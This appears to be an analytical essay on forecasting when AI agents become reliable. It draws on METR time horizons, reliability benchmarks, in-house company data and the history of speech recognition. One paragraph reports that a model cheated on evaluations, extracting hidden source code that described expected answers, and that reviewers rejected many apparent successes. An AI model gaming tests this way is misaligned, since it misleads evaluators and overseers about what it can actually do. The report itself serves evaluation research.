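Forecasters now ask when a higher benchmark score means people can rely on a general AI model, as they once asked about speech recognisers. One large language model may write software, summarise contracts and answer a company's telephone, so a good score on one kind of task is weak evidence about the others. The models are also improving much faster than speech recognisers ever did, which changes some of the lessons from the speech record.

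### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measure of progress in frontier AI models is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, then has the model try each task several times. It fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the much shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

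*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists both horizons for OpenAI's leading models in 2025. METR (2026) closely examined its figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March. In November it published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

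| Model | Measured | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | A little over 1 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | – |

*Figures from tdo, METR and Faisal. METR enlarged its set of tasks before each of the last two rows.*

The gap between the two horizons measures how gradually a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model could do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, the horizons would be equal. For Opus 4.6, one is about ten times as long as the other, so someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time has to give it tasks about a tenth as long as the headline figure.

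Part of that gap comes from a few failures on tasks that should be easy. METR fits its curve on the assumption that a model almost never fails very short tasks, so a handful of such failures flattens the whole curve. When METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, the gap shrank from tenfold to about fourfold. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record.

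METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. For Opus 4.6, extending the published curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while extending the adjusted curve gives about five and a half minutes. Many of the uses that speech recognisers were slowest to reach, such as unchecked medical notes, need at least 99% reliability.

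The 50% figures are also uncertain, though the trend is less so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

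### Repeated runs, reworded requests and rejected work

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Researchers have begun measuring how reliably AI agents, which are models that use software tools, carry out tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a score called pass^*k*, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all *k* attempts. Suppose GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. It would pass six attempts in a row on about 34% of all tasks. If every task had the same 50% chance, the figure would be under 2%. The failures cluster by task, much as recognition errors cluster by speaker, so a company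 can learn which jobs the agent handles and assign it only those.

That only works if future tasks resemble current ones, so *ReliabilityBench* also tests whether agents cope when instructions are reworded, or when a tool times out or returns an incomplete answer. Real users paraphrase, add irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through, just as drive-through customers do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds two more kinds of consistency. Agents are easier to audit if they reach the right answer the same way each time, and easier to budget for if their costs don't vary widely.

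Agents are also unreliable judges of their own success, as Ahuja's tests on financial filings showed. A worse problem is that a result can pass the test without solving the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, it found more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended so much on how METR scored such runs that a single figure would have meant little. *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers threw out at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

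#### What clients and maintainers accept

Even when a model passes a test without cheating, its work may not be good enough to use. The SWE-bench benchmark asks models to fix real problems in open-source software and scores them with automatic tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers of such projects rejected half of the changes that passed, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on 80% of the problems would produce acceptable work on about 40% of them.

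The best current models have the same trouble outside software. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this task too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

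The best field data come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives success rates for its own staff's use of agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Code is easier to test than most work, so work that is easy to check is evidently not always easy for AI.

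Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared in-house figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from benchmarks. The real tasks that models completed with 80% success were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

A 33-fold difference in task length corresponds to a smaller difference in failure rates. If success declines with task length as gradually as METR's curve for Opus 4.6 suggests, a model with an 80% benchmark horizon of about nine hours should fail about 3% of 16-minute tasks. OpenAI's agents failed about 20%, nearly seven times that rate. This gap is larger than the two to four times in ISIP's rule for speech recognition.

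The gap between AI models' performance on benchmarks and on employees' tasks may be smaller than Naam thinks. The benchmark figure is converted from a general index of test scores, not measured directly. Some of the tasks that employees give an agent may also be impossible as worded, an objection that Naam's article addresses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach an 80% success rate at any length.

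METR's own, simpler explanation is that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so its horizons describe what a new hire or a freelancer with no background could do in that time. Much office work depends on what employees already know about the project. Switchboard differed from call-centre conversations in a similar way.

### How the required success rate moves the date

The halving formula that described the delays in speech recognition also fits METR's curve when applied to the odds of failure (failures per success) instead of the failure rate. For example, a 20% failure rate means one failure for every four successes, or odds of 0.25.

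On METR's curve, the odds of failing a task of length *t* are (*t* / *h*)^*β*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success declines. The published figures for Opus 4.6 imply that *β* is about 0.6. Each doubling of the horizon therefore cuts the odds of failure on any given task by about a third. *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, so the odds halve about every seven months:

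months = 7 × log₂(odds of failure now / odds that the use can tolerate)

On the published curve, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 fails 44% of tasks that take a person eight hours, which is odds of failure of 0.78. Reaching 99% success would mean cutting those odds to 0.01. That is a little over six halvings, or about 44 months at seven months per halving.

The table repeats the calculation from two other starting points, METR's adjusted curve and OpenAI's in-house work. On METR's adjusted curve, success declines more steeply and the odds halve about every four months. For OpenAI's in-house work, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with the same *β* implies a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours, which agrees well with the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. This agreement only checks the shape of the curve, because both figures come from the same data.

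| Success rate required | METR's published curve | METR's adjusted curve | OpenAI's in-house tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Early 2027 | Late 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 95% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 | Late 2029 |
| 99% | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Early 2031 |

*When AI agents would reach each success rate on eight-hour tasks, if horizons keep doubling every 129 days.*

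On the published curve, the choice of success rate moves the date by nearly three years, and the choice between benchmark and in-house tasks moves it by about another year and a half. Both choices matter more than most arguments about whether the doubling time is four months or three and a half. The last column is probably optimistic, because Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. The 99% row is the least certain because it extends a curve that METR does not trust at that level.

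### Where the comparison with speech recognition breaks down

One large difference from the speech record, shown in the table, is the speed of improvement. If failures on a task halve every seven months, the time between the 50-cent uses and the $500 uses in the speech calculations is about four and a half years instead of 13 to 50. The uses should still become worthwhile in the same order, but someone who plans for decades between them could be badly wrong.

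Language models are also more general than earlier speech recognisers. AT&T's system recognised only five words, and its engineers could not have moved it into a hospital. A company that improves a language model today improves it for call centres, hospitals and software teams at once, and each can try the new version the same day. This removes much of the cost of building a separate system for each use. Developers still have to connect the model to a restaurant's till or a hospital's records, and an error in either place has the same consequences as before.

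Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, also estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, Harpy's cost of five dollars a sentence would drop below one cent in under two and a half years. Price alone will delay few uses of AI for long, although the newest models can still be expensive on the longest tasks. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

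Lower prices help little in uses where errors have serious consequences. Their main benefit is that users can afford more attempts and more checks, some of which models can do themselves. In Ahuja's study, though, self-checking saved human reviewers little work. A model that misread a contract the first time may well misread it the same way when it checks. Self-checking helps most when it doesn't depend on the judgement that produced the answer.

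#### When checking is cheap and exact

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest example. A small, trusted program can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, accepting it only if every step follows. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Mathematicians disagree over who deserves the credit, but the checked proof is correct, and confirming this didn't require trusting the agents or knowing how many had failed.

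The next month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the following day. Dependable results therefore came a day after the ability, compared with years after it for medical notes.

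If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one success 99.4% of the time, and an exact checker will find it. Without a checker, the same model would be wrong 19 times in 20. Retries help less if the model fails some tasks every time. With GPT-5's pattern of failures on tasks of around two hours, even unlimited retries and a perfect checker would raise its success rate only from about half to two-thirds.

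AT&T checked spoken card numbers against its list of real accounts in much the same way. No such list exists for checking a doctor's note or a business plan. Software falls in between, since tests are easy to run but miss much of what maintainers care about. Even in mathematics, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

Forecasters can expect reliable use of a model soon after its first successes on a task if a quick check catches nearly every error. The speech record is a much better guide for tasks where the only check is a careful reading by an expert.

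### Three forecasts about different dates

In November 2026, three well-known forecasts came out within three weeks of each other. The forecasters disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly predicting the dates of different events.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are mainly concerned with the adoption date. They expect the models to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own research, but don't assume this leads to superintelligence.

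Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has moved the other way, toward shorter timelines. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030, in large part because of how fast AI has progressed in mathematics. This forecast is about ability, so it is closer to predicting when AI will reach a benchmark than when people will adopt it.

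The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That ought to come last of the three because it requires machines to do everything dependably and people to let them.

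The main disagreement is over how far progress in mathematics carries over to work that no program can check. Patel's forecast depends on it carrying over to AI research, only some of which can be checked quickly. A researcher can tell within hours whether a change made a training run more efficient, but may need months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and OpenAI's in-house figures somewhat support that view for now. But those figures describe one moment, and the speech record shows the risk of treating the current bottleneck as permanent. Hannun did that with language understanding in 2021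 and was wrong within about four years.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern" on time and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled person a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so OpenAI's agents could meet it even though, by the company's own November data, they failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. ARPA's 1971 target was more useful to outsiders because it set a numerical limit on the system's errors.

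Current use is closest to what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. These figures count any use, so routine reliance must be lower, and the date of adoption for American business as a whole is not yet known. The figures are weak evidence against Patel's forecast, which is about what AI will be able to do.

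### Whether past over-optimism justifies a discount

People often argue that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, so we should expect AI advances to arrive later than new forecasts predict. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tested that view for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, by tracking down the original sources of many old predictions.

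The optimism was concentrated in the years from 1956 to 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994. Forecast dates for voice control in cars slipped in a similar way.

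Many of the famous predictions, including Bill Gates's about the keyboard, were more modest than their reputation. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

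A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than the quotations. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Interpolating linearly between 20 and 50 years puts the median forecast at around 2014. If such systems arrive in the late 2020s, that 42-year forecast will have been about 15 years too early. That is an error, but it doesn't fit the story that the field always thought success was imminent.

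Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, most experts learned from the failure and few discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. So the record contains perhaps one large episode of over-optimism about general AI, much of it from a small group of people. That is too little evidence to calculate how much to discount current forecasts. Muehlhauser was also unsure whether the critics of the time would have seemed persuasive.

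Recent forecasts of ability, by contrast, have often been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Within two months Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by November METR was reporting a horizon of a working week. The November figure comes from a different set of tasks, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Still, the median was almost certainly too low, even though Cotra is an experienced forecaster who knew the trend and had already adjusted for faster progress.

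The surveys of speech researchers also erred in both directions, with everyday products mostly arriving later than predicted and technical milestones earlier. Pushing back every AI forecast by the same amount would have made the milestone forecasts less accurate. It is more reasonable to leave forecasts that a model will pass a stated test unchanged and to push back forecasts that many people will depend on a product, especially if the forecaster sells it. How far to push them back should depend on what the product will be used for.

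### Writing a forecast that can be checked

The speech cases and the agent data suggest a few habits for anyone forecasting how a capability will spread:

1. Name one use, including the length and kind of task. "AI will replace programmers" covers thousands of uses with different dates.
2. State what an uncaught error costs and what failure rate that use can tolerate, before looking at any scores.
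3. Say who or what checks the result, how much each check costs and how many errors it misses.
4. Name the field test that would settle the question, and who would publish it.
5. Name the best competing method, which may be a website or a cheaper machine instead of a person.
6. Give separate dates for the benchmark, the sale, unsupervised use and adoption.

These lessons might apply to software, where many companies already use agents to write bug fixes that an engineer then reads. It is not yet clear when companies can stop reading them. For fixes that would take an engineer an hour to write, if a faulty one that reaches customers costs $2,000, and reading a fix costs $15 and misses one fault in ten, then reading is worth the cost until the failure rate falls to about 0.8%.

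On METR's published curve, Opus 4.6 failed about 18% of one-hour tasks in February 2026. If the odds of failure halved every seven months, agents would reach a 0.8% failure rate in late 2028. OpenAI's in-house figures imply a failure rate of about 36% in autumn 2026, which would move the date to spring 2030. A forecast based on the benchmark alone would be about a year and a half too early, even if the trend held.

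The alternative here to having people read the agent's fixes is a second AI system. Suppose it reviews each fix for a few cents and catches nine faults in ten, regardless of what kind of mistake the agent made. The agent could then fail up to 8% of the time before human reading was worth the cost, and the in-house date would move from spring 2030 to spring 2028. Most of that gain would disappear if the second system tended to miss the same faults as the agent. The forecast therefore depends on how often both miss the same fault, which has to be measured in use because neither system's benchmark scores would show it.

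The field test would measure the share of unread fixes that engineers later have to undo, at companies that didn't build the model. Tools that write these fixes are already on sale, and the dates above are for unsupervised use. Adoption would need a separate forecast, because more than half of software firms would have to stop reading the fixes, and some will keep an engineer to review them for the same reason that hospitals want a doctor's signature on a note.
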